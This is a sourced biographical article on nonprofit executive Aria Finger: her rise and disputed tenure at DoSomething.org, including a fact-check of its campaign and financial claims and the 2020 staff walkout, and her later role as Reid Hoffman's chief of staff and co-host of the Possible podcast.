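# Aria Finger: her career from DoSomething.org to the Possible podcast

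## How did Aria Finger rise from associate to chief operating officer of DoSomething.org?

Aria Finger (born 1983) is an American nonprofit executive who spent about fifteen years at DoSomething.org, a New York charity that runs volunteering and civic campaigns for young people. She joined at entry level in 2005 and became chief executive in October 2015. She is now chief of staff to the investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and the two have hosted *Possible*, a podcast about technology, since March 2023.

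### DoSomething.org and Nancy Lublin

The actor Andrew Shue and Michael Sanchez founded DoSomething.org in 1993. The charity runs campaigns that each ask young people to do one simple thing for a cause, such as collecting used jeans or swabbing a cheek to join the bone marrow registry. Staff choose subjects partly by tracking which causes get the most attention on the website, then ask specialists what would help (Whitley, 2016, in a profile of Finger). In its tax return for 2018, which Siviq's *Do Something Inc* reproduces, the charity promised tasks that members can do "without money, a car, or an old person (anyone over 25)".

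Teenagers sign up for DoSomething.org online or by text message. According to Upworthy's *She started fighting injustice as a kid*, new members say which causes they care about, how much time they have and what skills they can offer. The charity matches them with a campaign, sends instructions and invites them to share photos of their progress. Its membership figures count sign-ups, so a "member" may have volunteered many times or never.

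DoSomething.org doesn't charge its members. "Most teens don't have credit cards or disposable income," Finger said in a January 2010 release from the clothing chain Aeropostale. Much of the organization's money came instead from companies that sponsored campaigns to reach teenagers, so finding sponsors was one of the most important jobs there.

Nancy Lublin ran the charity for the first ten years of Finger's time there. She had founded Dress for Success, which supplies women with clothes for job interviews, and she took over DoSomething.org in 2003, when the charity owed $250,000 and had just let most of its staff go, according to Koenig (2015), in *Nancy Lublin, CEO of DoSomething.org Moves to Crisis Charity She Founded*. She liked to call herself its "chief old person". Her next charity grew out of this one. Young people had begun replying to DoSomething.org's text messages with accounts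 of suicidal feelings and other troubles, and in 2013 Lublin founded Crisis Text Line to offer them counselling by text. She left to run it in 2015, which opened the top job to Finger. (The NonProfit Times' *NOW Adds To Sector’s Rapid CEO Departures* has Lublin founding DoSomething.org and Finger succeeding her in 2013. Both are mistakes.)

### From associate to chief operating officer

Finger majored in economics and political science at Washington University in St. Louis and graduated in 2005, magna cum laude according to the biography on her website. Other economics students were going into consulting and finance, but she applied to nonprofits because she "wanted to show my classmates that not-for-profits could be efficient, effective", as she explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Young CEO Seizes Opportunity to Sell Her Group’s Expertise* (2016). She had given much the same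 reason a year earlier in *OWN IT Speaker Profiles* in The Hoya, a Georgetown student newspaper, and attributed it to her "stubborn self". WashU's 2013 alumni profile, *Social Change Through Spit and Thumb Socks*, adds that she wanted to work for a socially conscious nonprofit in New York and came across a listing from a charity she had never heard of.

Finger started in August 2005, aged 22, as an associate on a staff of six. The staff was so small that an associate did a bit of everything, from running campaigns to writing for the website. She was later director of business development, chief marketing officer and chief operating officer. At 24, she cold-called big companies and secured six-figure partnerships, according to the charity's press release *DoSomething.org COO Selected as Youngest 2012 Honoree in Crain's New York Business* (2012).

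Sources differ on when Finger became chief operating officer. The charity's release said she rose from associate to chief operating officer in five years, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that she had held the post for five years before October 2015, so both point to 2010. But Aeropostale's *Teens Nationwide Mobilize Their Communities for the Largest Jeans Drive Ever* (2012), issued three weeks before the charity's release, still lists her as chief marketing officer. The retailer most likely reused an old title.

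As chief operating officer she had, in Lublin's words, "half the company reporting to her", and was responsible for every campaign, most marketing partnerships and all corporate revenue. The charity credited her with more than tripling its corporate funding between 2007 and 2011 and with raising annual teen participation by over 400 per cent, but it published neither the starting nor the final figures. By 2013 its staff had grown from six to 45, and its membership from under 100,000 to 2.1 million.

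Koenig reported that DoSomething.org's 2014 revenue was $24 million, while the tax-return figures in InfluenceWatch's *Do Something Inc* show $12.9 million. Donated services may account for some of the gap, since charities can count them in their audited accounts but leave them off their tax returns. In 2018, about $5.1 million of DoSomething.org's audited revenue was not included on its tax return.

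One of Finger's projects in the post was a scheme to pay off up to $20,000 of an employee's undergraduate debt after five years at the charity. She argued that debt keeps people from poorer families out of charity work, and that an organisation with members from every income group should have staff from every income group too. The waiting period kept the scheme small, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy expected three employees to have used it by the end of 2016.

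In 2011 the World Economic Forum made Finger one of its first Global Shapers, a programme for people under 30, and it invited her to its Davos meeting the following January. In 2012 *Crain's New York Business* put her on its cover and on its "40 Under 40" list, where she was the youngest person that year. The World Economic Forum chose her as a Young Global Leader in 2016. She also taught a course on the business of nonprofit management at New York University for five years as an adjunct professor.

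### Teens for Jeans

The campaign mentioned most often in Finger's biographies is Teens for Jeans. DoSomething.org had found that young people arriving at homeless shelters often asked first for jeans, which shelters had trouble getting because of the cost. To collect jeans on the scale it wanted, the charity needed a partner with shops. Staff listed retailers and cold-called them until they reached Aeropostale, a mall chain that sold mainly to 14- to 17-year-olds, according to PR News' *One Leg at a Time*. Several biographies say Finger created or launched the campaign. PR News does not name the caller, but the claim is at least plausible because the charity says she was cold-calling sponsors at 24, her age in 2007, the year before the first drive.

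The first drive ran from 22 January to 10 February 2008. Anyone who brought worn jeans of any brand to an Aeropostale shop got 20 per cent off a new pair, and the partners hoped to collect 100,000 pairs, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Teens for Jeans* (2008). The discount later rose to 25 per cent. The jeans went to local shelters, and the partners had selected 600 shelters by the fourth drive, according to Aeropostale (2011).

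Schools did much of the collecting. DoSomething.org sent flyers, posters and stickers to any school that signed up, and students ran their own drives and took the jeans to a shop. In 2011 the school that collected the most pairs won $5,000 and a party. Aeropostale gained customers from the 2011 drive, which brought hundreds of thousands of young people, with their teachers and mothers, into its shops "during a slow retail time", according to an award entry for the drive, Engage for Good's *Teens for Jeans*.

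The charity checked its annual total by comparing a count of the jeans at Aeropostale shops with what participants had reported on the campaign website. Nearly all the published figures therefore come from the two partners. Scout Life's *Pants for the Needy* gives the total for 2008, and Aeropostale (2010) gives those for 2009 and 2010. The 2011 figures come from *Jeans for Teens Collects Over One Million Pairs of Jeans* (2011), a release reposted by Coalition for the Homeless, a recipient charity. Figures for later years come from Aeropostale's 2012 release, PR News, Aeropostale (2014), The Chronicle of Philanthropy and a campaign announcement, Look to the Stars' *Jenna Ortega Kicks Off DoSomething.org's 2020 Teens for Jeans Campaign*.

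| Drive | Pairs that year | Running total, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | over 125,000 | |
| 2009 | 200,000 | |
| 2010 | over 625,000, including 100,000 new pairs from Aeropostale | |
| 2011 | 542,000 | over 1.2 million |
| 2012 | 1,000,000 | over 2.5 million |
| 2013 | | 3.5 million |
| 2014 | | over 4 million |
| 2015 | 800,000 | |
| To January 2020 | | over 5 million |

The reported jeans totals are mostly consistent. The first five drives add up to about 2.5 million, as announced, though the first four add up to nearly 1.5 million and the partners claimed only "over 1.2 million". DoSomething.org was less precise in its Crain's release, where Finger said 1.2 million had been collected "in the last year", in the same month that Aeropostale announced one million. Five million pairs by 2020 is still a believable total, and Finger's website claims "over 5 million pairs of jeans for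 homeless youth".

Her 2018 speaker biography for the Aspen Ideas Festival claims instead that the campaign "has clothed over five million homeless teenagers". Nobody counted the teenagers, and the claim would be true only if every pair went to a different person. Five million is also about three times the 1.7 million homeless teenagers that DoSomething.org estimated for the whole country. The figure is not impossible, since different people are homeless in different years, but there is no evidence for it.

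Claims about the jeans drive had for some time counted each pair collected as one person clothed. When the 2010 drive passed 625,000 pairs, Finger said that "close to a third" of homeless children in the United States and Canada would receive jeans. The award entry for 2011 describes 542,000 pairs as "clothing one third of all homeless youth", a fraction that comes from dividing 542,000 by 1.7 million. The claimed fraction rose after the million-pair drive. VoiceAmerica's *Aria Finger*, a biography from her years as chief operating officer, says the campaign clothed half of all homeless children in America each year, and by 2017 Sustainable Brands' *Aria Finger* gave the figure as "over half of all homeless teens". Upworthy more carefully describes the drive as collecting *enough* jeans to clothe half of them.

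The bone marrow campaign, Give a Spit About Cancer, had far smaller numbers but better evidence of its effect, because a transplant has a known recipient, unlike a bag of jeans left at a shop. By 2013, about 10,000 people had joined the registry through the campaign, leading to 80 matches and 20 transplants. Finger called it "our smallest campaign, but our most impactful".

### The consultancy

Sponsors who had seen DoSomething.org reach teenagers began to ask how it did so. Some wanted a staff member to spend a full day teaching their employees about social media. "But a full day? No, we had day jobs," Finger told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. She saw a market in these requests, wrote a business plan and recruited the first clients.

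The consultancy opened in June 2013 with Finger as president. She stayed on as chief operating officer and planned to split her time equally between the two jobs. It was first called TMI, for "too much information", a joke about how much the charity knew about young people. *Nonprofit Group to Help For-Profit Marketers Reach Youth* (2013), by Stuart Elliott of The New York Times, lists its services as research, advice on mobile phones and text messaging, social media and website production. Pearson, the education company, was an early client and wanted help with products for teaching English in countries such as Brazil and China. By early 2015 the agency was working for Keds, Foot Locker and H&R Block, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Youth Charity’s Marketing Arm Helps Companies Reach Millennials* (2015). A year later its clients included Microsoft, PricewaterhouseCoopers and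 the Malala Fund.

Finger ruled out liquor and tobacco companies but was more relaxed about soft drinks, telling Elliott that she drank a Diet Coke now and then. Elliott also asked whether a nonprofit agency had an unfair advantage over firms that pay tax. Finger answered that the real advantage was "our access to young people", and that TMI might one day become a for-profit company. American charities owe tax on income from business unrelated to their purpose. DoSomething.org reported no such income in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2017, so it evidently treated consulting for companies as part of its charitable work.

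The agency became TMI Strategy and then, probably in 2018, DoSomething Strategic. That year's Aspen biography still uses TMI Strategy, as does *Meredith Ferguson*, the MediaPost author page for the agency's managing director, who joined the site in March 2018. But the charity's return for 2018 lists Ferguson as director of "DS Strategic". Finger's own biography uses the newest name even when describing the agency's launch in 2013.

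All the agency's profits went to the charity, but the amount is less clear because the published figures mix fees with profit. In September 2016 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that TMI had generated $5.4 million in unrestricted revenue for DoSomething.org in three years. The charity could spend unrestricted revenue on anything, including rent and salaries, whereas grants are often tied to a project. The term doesn't indicate whether the $5.4 million was TMI's fees or its profit.

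The tax returns suggest that the $5.4 million was fees rather than profit. Consulting income falls under "program service revenue", which InfluenceWatch lists as $882,500 for 2013, $1.01 million for 2014, $2.06 million for 2015 and $2.15 million for 2016. The total is about $5.4 million if only two-thirds of 2016 is counted, to reach roughly the date of the article. Some of that probably came from outside TMI, since the 2013 figure includes months before the agency opened and the charity had $336,695 on the same line in 2012. But for $5.4 million to be profit, the agency would have had to run at almost no cost.

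The same line was $1.9 million in 2017 and $2.465 million in 2018, which brings the total since 2013 to about $10.5 million. That fits a 2019 conference biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Aria Finger*, which says the agency had brought in "over $10million in revenue to date". So the $10 million is gross fees too, over a longer period. Finger repeats the figure on her website and adds that the consultancy "has donated over $5 million to DoSomething.org". The $5 million is probably the surplus, which would mean that about half of the fees remained after costs.

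The returns cannot confirm that. The consultancy was a unit of the charity, which reported no related organisations in 2017, so its "donation" was an internal transfer that is not listed separately. The $5 million figure may also come from the $5.4 million of 2016, in which case it is a total of fees misdescribed as gifts.

The most reliable figure is the $2.465 million that The NonProfit Times identified as consulting income for 2018. These fees, before costs, made up about 27 per cent of the charity's $9.2 million revenue that year. Contributions and grants brought in $6.2 million.

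## What did she do as chief executive, and why did staff walk out in 2020?

Nancy Lublin announced on 14 April 2015 that she would leave DoSomething.org to run Crisis Text Line, and the charity appointed Finger to succeed her at the end of October. The handover followed a long-established succession plan, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The charity's tax filings, as listed by Siviq, show Finger as chief executive from 1 November 2015.

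Lublin told Koenig that she was leaving partly because the largest youth organisation in America ought to have a chief executive of Finger's age, 32. The charity had 3.6 million registered members at the time, and Lublin called it bigger than the Boy Scouts. Finger also inherited Lublin's joke title. A 2017 Advertising Week speaker biography calls her "CEO and Chief Old Person".

Nearly a year into the job, Finger said that she and Lublin communicated two or three times a week, and called Lublin "the best secret weapon". Finger's base salary was $197,812 in 2016, her first full year in charge, and rose to $229,016 in 2020.

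### Easier first campaigns and a staff survey

In her first year, Finger mainly aimed to get DoSomething.org's existing members to volunteer more. The charity began steering new members to campaigns that were easy to finish. Finger reasoned that a young person needs a "first quick win", after which the charity can move them on to a campaign that takes four or five weeks to organise. In September 2016, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that members' volunteer activity in their first 30 days had doubled in six months.

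That is a large change, but the charity gave no figures to support it. Easy tasks also almost always raise a count of activity, because more people finish them. The better test of Finger's idea would be how many of the new volunteers went on to the longer campaigns, but the article doesn't include that number.

She also introduced a staff happiness survey. It asked employees about the charity's culture, their managers and whether the organisation was meeting its diversity goals, and it left room for suggestions. Three changes came out of the first round:

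- New supervisors got an online guide to managing people.
- Interns could apply for help with housing and transport costs.
- The charity stopped matching retirement savings at 1 per cent of salary and paid every employee the same flat amount, which favours the lower paid.

Finger told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that culture had less to do with scooters and free lunches than with "how you're treated". The employees who went on strike in 2020 objected to her treatment of staff, and one complained that she received constant feedback and did not act on it.

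Finger's website also describes the charity's first overhaul of pay equity. It says that people of colour came to make up half of the highest-paid employees, with Black employees making up a quarter, and that a recruitment drive produced a board that was 40 per cent people of colour and 30 per cent Black. It gives no dates for these figures. The website also says that DoSomething.org made The NonProfit Times' list of the best nonprofits to work for every year she ran the charity, and came second in 2019 and 2020.

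### Campaigns and voter registration

Finger wanted the charity to choose its campaigns by watching what young people did as well as by asking them. Surveys and focus groups had shown that teenagers worried more about paying for college than about getting in, so the charity began to offer scholarships. According to her website, these made millions of young people aware of the charity. Staff also used an internal chat channel to collect whatever interested their age group that day, hoping to spot causes before they became movements.

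One of her favourite campaigns was Sincerely, Us, in which members made Ramadan cards in response to hate crimes against Muslims. They sent 41,287 cards, which went to every mosque in the United States, according to a 2021 *New York Amsterdam News* article by Greer, a political scientist. Another campaign collected 585,965 period products for shelters.

The largest change of direction was towards elections. By her own account, Finger raised over $11 million for the charity's expansion into civic work, and it registered over 350,000 young voters. Greer gives 118,706 registrations for 2018. The charity had added 130,000 in 2020 by early September, according to Vice's *Employees of Social Change Nonprofit Stage Walkout to Protest ‘Racial Abuse’* (2020). Those total about 249,000, so roughly 100,000 more must have come from other years and from the last weeks before the November 2020 election.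 That is believable, since registration drives are usually busiest just before the deadline, but all the numbers seem to come from the charity or its staff.

### Members

The membership figures from Finger's time are consistent with each other. Koenig's figure was 3.6 million in April 2015, Finger cited 5 million in a September 2016 interview, and her 2018 Aspen Ideas Festival biography listed six million in 131 countries. Her website says only that membership passed 5 million while she was chief executive. The charity had hoped to get there sooner, with a goal in its mission statement of 5 million members "by 2015". That sentence was still in its tax return for 2021.

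These totals don't show how many members were active. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's 2026 biography of Finger's successor says that DoSomething.org has mobilised over 8 million young people since it began, and that just over 1 million use its platform today. Finger's biographies don't give a comparable figure for active members, so the growth from 3.6 million to six million is mainly evidence that the charity was good at getting people to sign up.

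### The pandemic and the reserves

When schools closed in the spring of 2020, the charity offered members activities they could do at home or at a distance: helping isolated older people, learning to manage money, and looking after their own and their friends' mental health. Finger argued that adults were telling teenagers only what they could not do. She made the case for this work to marketers on ANA's *Beyond Profit Podcast* (2020) that April, and discussed young people's mental health in an interview on the radio programme The Business of Giving.

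Her website credits her financial management with keeping every employee on full salary through at least the end of 2020. It says she had doubled the charity's cash reserves to 19 months of operating costs. Both numbers can be checked against the tax returns displayed by Siviq. Net assets are what the charity owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
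| 2015 | $11.6 million | $11.4 million | $13.2 million |
| 2016 | $8.9 million | $10.0 million | $12.1 million |
| 2017 | $14.1 million | $10.1 million | $16.2 million |
| 2018 | $9.2 million | $10.3 million | $14.9 million |
| 2019 | $13.7 million | $11.1 million | $17.8 million |
| 2020 | $8.3 million | $11.4 million | $14.9 million |

The 19-month figure is correct if it refers to net assets at the end of 2019, which would have covered 19.2 months of spending at that year's rate. But donors had restricted $2.8 million of those assets to particular uses, and the rest would have covered about 16 months.

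The doubling is harder to support. At the end of 2015, two months after Finger took over, net assets were $13.2 million, enough to cover nearly 14 months of spending. They grew by about a third over the next four years. They almost doubled from the end of 2013, when they were $9.3 million, but Finger was still chief operating officer for much of that time. Cash, a narrower measure, may have doubled.

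Besides its reserves, the charity had a federal loan to help cover salaries. It ended 2020 owing $1.1 million under the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent employers money to keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Its revenue fell by 40 per cent that year while its spending rose slightly, leaving a deficit of $3.1 million. Consulting income was $1.3 million, a little over half of what it had been in 2018. Still, Finger had built up enough money for the charity to survive the year.

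### The accusations of June 2020

The staff dispute began at Crisis Text Line. In June 2020, as protests against racism spread across the United States, employees staged a virtual walkout over what they described as racism and bullying under Lublin. The board fired her on 12 June and admitted it had known of concerns about her conduct since 2018, according to CNN's *Crisis Text Line CEO fired amid staff revolt*. Lublin did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

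The same month, former employees of DoSomething.org, many of them Black, began saying on Twitter that they had faced discrimination at the charity when Lublin ran it. The accusations concerned a period before Finger became chief executive, but she had been Lublin's chief operating officer for about five years.

Finger replied in a series of tweets on the day of Lublin's dismissal. She acknowledged her responsibility in those years and "the power that I could have used, to better support my colleagues". She wrote that she had not done enough about racial inequity, especially inside the organisation, and added, "Not even close." She also said the board was reviewing the matter.

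According to a summary by Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers, staff alleged in their September letter that Finger had called the former employees' posts untrue, or had described them as "standard-issued American forms of microaggression and racism". The summary doesn't make clear where or to whom she allegedly said this. If the allegation is accurate, she was more dismissive elsewhere than on Twitter.

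### The investigation and Finger's return

The board asked Finger to take a leave of absence in June and commissioned a legal investigation, which lasted about eight weeks. She returned on 17 August "with the unanimous approval of the board", according to a board statement quoted by The NonProfit Times. Reid Hoffman, for whom she later worked, had left the board in July, according to the charity's 2020 tax return, so he did not take part in approving her return.

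Vice reported that the investigation had found no explicit bias or discriminatory intent during Finger's tenure. The board did not publish the full report, so its exact wording and evidence are unknown. One striking employee wrote on Twitter that the board had summarised the findings as "culture issues" involving professionalism, staffing and inclusion. If so, the investigators did find problems, but not ones the board considered grounds for removing Finger.

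The reported finding covers only explicit bias and intent during Finger's tenure. It counts in her favour on the most serious charge, deliberate discrimination, but much of what the staff alleged could still be true. They complained of things such as tokenism and microaggressions (small slights that a person may not mean as insults), which can occur without explicit bias or intent. If "tenure" means her time as chief executive, the finding also doesn't settle the June accusations, which were about the years under Lublin.

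The board thanked Finger for her cooperation and said it was confident that she and her team would carry out a set of "initial changes". It promised to meet regularly with the employee resource groups, which are staff networks for people who share a background, and to hire a human resources specialist with experience in diversity and inclusion. The specialist would set up clear ways to report complaints, put fair pay and promotion practices into writing, and oversee training programmes for Black, Indigenous and other employees of colour. Since the board still needed to promise written rules on pay, the pay overhaul described on Finger's website was evidently incomplete.

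Some of this seems to have happened, although perhaps only after Finger left. The charity's 2021 tax return, on Siviq, mentions an outside audit of pay equity and lists a vice-president for "people & culture" among its senior posts. The 2020 return does not list that post. The charity also paid a consulting firm $112,175 in 2021 for strategic planning and human resources support.

### The walkout

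On 8 September 2020, three weeks after Finger's return, 24 employees stopped work and said they would not come back until she resigned. Vice put the total staff at 50. The NonProfit Times (2020) got the same numbers from an employee but added that the 50 excluded the executive team, so the strikers made up slightly less than half of the whole organisation.

The strikers made up much of DoSomething's public-facing staff. Their petition on OrganizeFor, *Aria Finger, Resign as DoSomething’s CEO*, claimed that everyone in fundraising and marketing had walked out, along with all but one of the campaigns team. Some of the strikers had been working on the voter registration drive, and the presidential election was eight weeks away.

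The strikers sent Finger and the board two letters. Younger employees wrote one, and employees over 25 signed the other in support. In a press statement, the strikers said they were acting in solidarity with current and former colleagues, "largely Black women", who they alleged had endured racial abuse. The younger employees denied being on a witch hunt. They conceded that Finger's resignation would not solve all the charity's problems, but argued that keeping her meant protecting a harmful leader at the expense of a safe workplace.

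Staff objected partly to how the board had handled the investigation. In a statement posted on Twitter, the organisers said that staff had taken part expecting the investigation to begin a serious effort against discrimination, and now believed that neither Finger nor the board intended to make one. The striking employee who described the "culture issues" said that the board had refused to release even an anonymised version of the report. Without it, staff who had given evidence could not see how the investigators had weighed their evidence, and had to accept the conclusion from the board that had just reinstated Finger. The board may have had good reasons to withhold the report, since witnesses in a staff of about 50 are easy to identify.

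The charity's side is less well documented because it said little. Its press team did not answer The NonProfit Times on the day of the walkout, and the strikers said that afternoon that they had heard nothing from the board or management. The petition later included a complaint that Finger and the board still had not recognised them. Finger's only direct comments on the dispute in the press coverage are her June tweets, which predate both the investigation and the walkout. Her website does not mention the dispute, but it lists a course in leadership for racial equity that she took at the University of Virginia.

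The two press reports of the walkout date from its first day, so they do not cover how it ended or when the strikers went back to work. The charity reported $799,842 in legal fees for the year, nearly all paid to one New York firm for "legal and consulting" work. The investigation took place that year, but the tax return does not connect the payment to it.

### Departure

Finger stayed on as chief executive for about six months after the walkout rather than resigning in September. The 2021 tax return lists her in that role "thru 03/21", and Intellispect, another site that displays charity filings, has the same date.

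The charity paid her $276,699 for those last months of work. Of that, $39,364 was base salary, roughly two months' pay at her 2020 rate. Most of the rest was a sum of $231,000, slightly more than her base salary for all of 2020. The return includes no explanation of this sum, which could have been severance, a bonus or other deferred pay.

DeNora Getachew took over as chief executive in April 2021. She is a lawyer who had worked on elections and government reform, and had run the New York office of Generation Citizen, a charity that promotes civics teaching in schools. DoSomething.org paid a recruitment firm $103,868 in 2021 for an executive search, probably the one that led to her appointment. She was still chief executive in 2026.

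Neither the tax return nor Greer's column on the appointment gives a reason for Finger's departure. The strikers had demanded it, but there is no evidence that the walkout caused it. Her successor drew on the reserves she left. DoSomething.org spent more than it earned in every year from 2020 to 2024, and its net assets fell from $14.9 million at the end of Finger's last full year to $4.7 million.

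## How did she come to work for Reid Hoffman and co-host Possible?

Finger left DoSomething.org in March 2021 and was working for Reid Hoffman by November 2022. Hoffman co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn in 2003 and joined Microsoft's board after Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, according to a U.S. Department of Defense biography. He is also an investor at the venture capital firm Greylock and co-founded Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi (Wharton Executive Education's *Reid Hoffman*).

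### Between the charity and Hoffman's office

In 2021 Finger was a judge for the MacArthur Foundation's Stronger Democracy Awards. Her website mentions her own consulting practice in the present tense but doesn't name its clients. She may have kept it up on the side while working for Hoffman.

Her biographies don't give the date she joined him. Shannon Farley's Forbes profile of her, published on 15 November 2022, had "Reid Hoffman's Chief Of Staff" in its headline, so Finger started within 20 months of leaving the charity.

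Farley had her own interest in the subject. She co-founded and directs Fast Forward, which supports nonprofits that build technology and lists Hoffman among its funders. The list is more recent than the profile, so he may have started giving later. Three weeks before the profile, Farley (2022), in *The Next Opportunity For Tech Philanthropy*, had also urged donors to back "high-growth tech nonprofits", a term she called brand new. She meant charities that had proved there was demand for their software and were on the way to supporting themselves from revenue. The profile's headline put Finger "on the vanguard" of scaling such groups. Farley's interest is relevant to her praise of Finger, but it doesn't cast doubt on the job title.

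Finger and Hoffman were already connected through DoSomething.org's board. He was still a director when the board asked her to take leave in June 2020, so he would have known about the accusations when he hired her. Her website doesn't cover how they first met or why he chose her.

### The chief of staff job

Finger works with Hoffman on his business investments, philanthropy, "thought leadership" and political work. Her speaker biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education and technology conference, has a similar list but leaves out politics and adds "content efforts", which would include the podcast.

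Hoffman has a lot to coordinate. Besides Microsoft's board, his Wharton biography lists four other company boards, including that of the self-driving vehicle company Aurora, and five nonprofit boards. He has also donated to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

Opportunity@Work, one of those nonprofits, is the clearest example of how her work may overlap with his. It tries to open up jobs to skilled people without college degrees. Hoffman is on its board, and Finger is a board observer, which normally means she attends meetings but cannot vote. She may well be there on his behalf, though her biography lists the seat as one of her own positions.

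Finger is also a full director of Ameelio, a technology nonprofit that aims to end mass incarceration. Her website lists prison reform among her main causes. She used to be on the boards of the petition site Change.org, the charity Care for the Homeless and a group called Collectively. Her World Economic Forum profile still lists the first two, but most of it is out of date. It gives her title as Hoffman's chief of staff but then describes her as chief executive of DoSomething.org, with plans "for 2020 and beyond".

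### How Possible began

Hoffman had hosted *Masters of Scale*, a podcast about entrepreneurship, since 2017, according to his website. Wonder Media Network, which produced *Possible*, writes in *Possible with Reid Hoffman* that he wanted the show to persuade "his influential peer set and beyond" that technology is necessary to benefit humanity and a reason for optimism. The company also complains of "doom and gloom" about AI. Each episode is about what the future would look like if everything broke "humanity's way".

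There is no published reason for choosing Finger as co-host. She was an experienced public speaker who had appeared at the Aspen Ideas Festival and on a Davos panel with the prime minister of Jordan about youth unemployment. Her job already covered Hoffman's content, so the podcast was at least partly an extension of that job.

The trailer came out on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and billed the model as "another kind of guest". For each episode, GPT-4 wrote one or more short stories about a hopeful future in the guest's field, and the guest responded to them. The first interview appeared the next morning, so the makers had evidently been using GPT-4 before the public could. Hoffman was a major early investor in OpenAI.

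The first guest was the comedian Trevor Noah, who had left *The Daily Show* three months earlier. The episode was about what would happen if television could be tailored to each viewer, and GPT-4 wrote him a story on that theme about a future programme, the "AI-ly Show". He also reviewed some light bulb jokes that AI had written.

The stories gave guests who were scientists and engineers something specific to correct. In the second episode, Kim Budil, director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, discussed how to get from the lab's December 2022 fusion breakthrough to working power stations. She responded to one story about scaling up fusion and another about Karachi's move to fusion power. Saul Griffith, who argues for replacing fuel-burning machines with electric ones, received a plan for electrifying all of society that GPT-4 generated from his book. The episode notes included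 the question of whether the plan was "too fantastical" or did not go far enough.

### Finger's two roles

On guest episodes, Finger and Hoffman interview the guest together. The Noah episode runs for 64 minutes. According to the timings in the show's feed, Hoffman's *Possible* (2023), Noah talked about AI, jobs and capitalism before he got to the GPT-4 story, and later answered a round of quick questions. Finger and Hoffman then discussed the conversation in a ten-minute "debrief". The Budil and Griffith episodes end the same way.

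Finger also interviews Hoffman. By spring 2024 the show was running shorter episodes called "Reid riffs" between the guest interviews, in which "Aria asks Reid" for his views, according to the listing in Hoffman's *Possible*. Some followed up on a guest's subject. After the journalist Kara Swisher came on to talk about the media and TikTok, Finger asked Hoffman about technology journalists' responsibilities and the proposed TikTok ban. In another riff she asked what AI investments he wanted to see at home and abroad, and he responded to public scepticism about the technology.

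An episode from 13 May 2026, "Anthropic's push into finance", divides the work in much the same way. Hoffman explained why cryptocurrency could help AI agents prove who they are and pay for things, and what layoffs at Coinbase and Cloudflare showed about companies reorganising around AI. He and Finger discussed what Anthropic's move would mean for accuracy, regulation and fraud, and he answered listeners' questions about "AI slop". The format is designed to draw out Hoffman's views, and the episode notes credit several opinions to him and none to Finger alone.

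It is also hard to tell which questions are Finger's. Wonder Media Network's staff booked the guests, trained the hosts, and worked with Hoffman's team on each episode's questions and structure.

Finger works for Hoffman, which makes interviewing him awkward. The show's general description calls them both hosts, and KQED's *Possible*, a programme page from the San Francisco public radio station that also broadcast the show, introduces "entrepreneur Reid Hoffman and writer Aria Finger". A listener would not learn from either description that Hoffman employs Finger.

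This matters most when the subject is one of Hoffman's own companies. On 27 May 2026 he described his work at Manas AI, which uses AI to look for new drugs, and argued that medicine could be one of the biggest opportunities in AI. Finger was the only other person in the conversation. Many of the AI tools on the show also came from companies he had a stake in or helped govern: GPT-4 from OpenAI, Pi from Inflection and Copilot from Microsoft.

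The guests are more varied than that might suggest. Swisher discussed whether training AI on other people's work is stealing, and the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. Another guest was Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. The group rebroadcast his interview on its own podcast in *FEED DROP*, and admitted that this might surprise listeners because it had criticised the "move fast" mentality that Hoffman had championed. The original was probably the *Possible* episode of 19 November 2025, "Our AI blindspot: incentives over intentions", which is almost exactly the same length.

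### Awards and changes of format

The Noah interview won a 2024 Webby, an award for work on the internet, for best individual podcast episode. The Webby Awards' *Possible* (2024) lists Hoffman as the entrant and credits him and Finger as hosts. His acceptance speech, which the Webbys limit to five words, was "Impossible Is Actually I'm Possible."

Wonder Media Network advertises that the show reached fifth place among technology podcasts on Apple and eighth on Spotify, but doesn't say when. It also says the show is in the top 2 per cent of podcasts worldwide, which is less impressive than it sounds because most podcasts have very few listeners.

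*Possible* was first released in seasons and later became a weekly, year-round show. Its use of AI also changed. By spring 2024, the show's description no longer listed a story as part of every episode, and AI tools instead supplied facts, prompted guests or demonstrated their abilities. The Swisher interview included a response from Pi about the newspaper owner Patrick Soon-Shiong, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, heard Copilot's suggestions for getting more businesses to use it.

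Finger and Hoffman also began to talk more about the news. On 26 November 2025 they spent 16 minutes on AI stories involving the church, cybersecurity and Disney, according to Podurama's episode listing, *Possible podcast*. The following week they recorded a live episode with a founder of Wispr Flow, a dictation app. Their two conversations in May 2026 each lasted over half an hour.

Finger does not appear in every episode. The notes for the six released between 6 May and 5 June 2026 name these hosts:

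| Date | Subject | Hosts named |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | The digital artist Beeple | Hoffman |
| 13 May | Anthropic and finance | Hoffman and Finger |
| 20 May | Rebroadcast of another podcast, *Pioneers of AI* | Neither |
| 27 May | Where AI creates lasting value | Hoffman and Finger |
| 3 June | Kanjun Qiu, head of the AI company Imbue | Hoffman and Finger |
| 5 June | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | Hoffman |

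Hoffman did two of the three guest interviews without Finger, including the one with the head of a company whose board he had served on. She was in both episodes about Hoffman's own views. Six episodes are too few to show that she was stepping back from interviewing guests.

### Her current position

Finger's website lists chief of staff to Hoffman as her current job, and she was still co-hosting *Possible* in June 2026. In September, Hoffman announced that he was also joining the investment firm Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner, to help European AI founders find talent, contacts and capital in Silicon Valley (Dina, 2026, *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner*).
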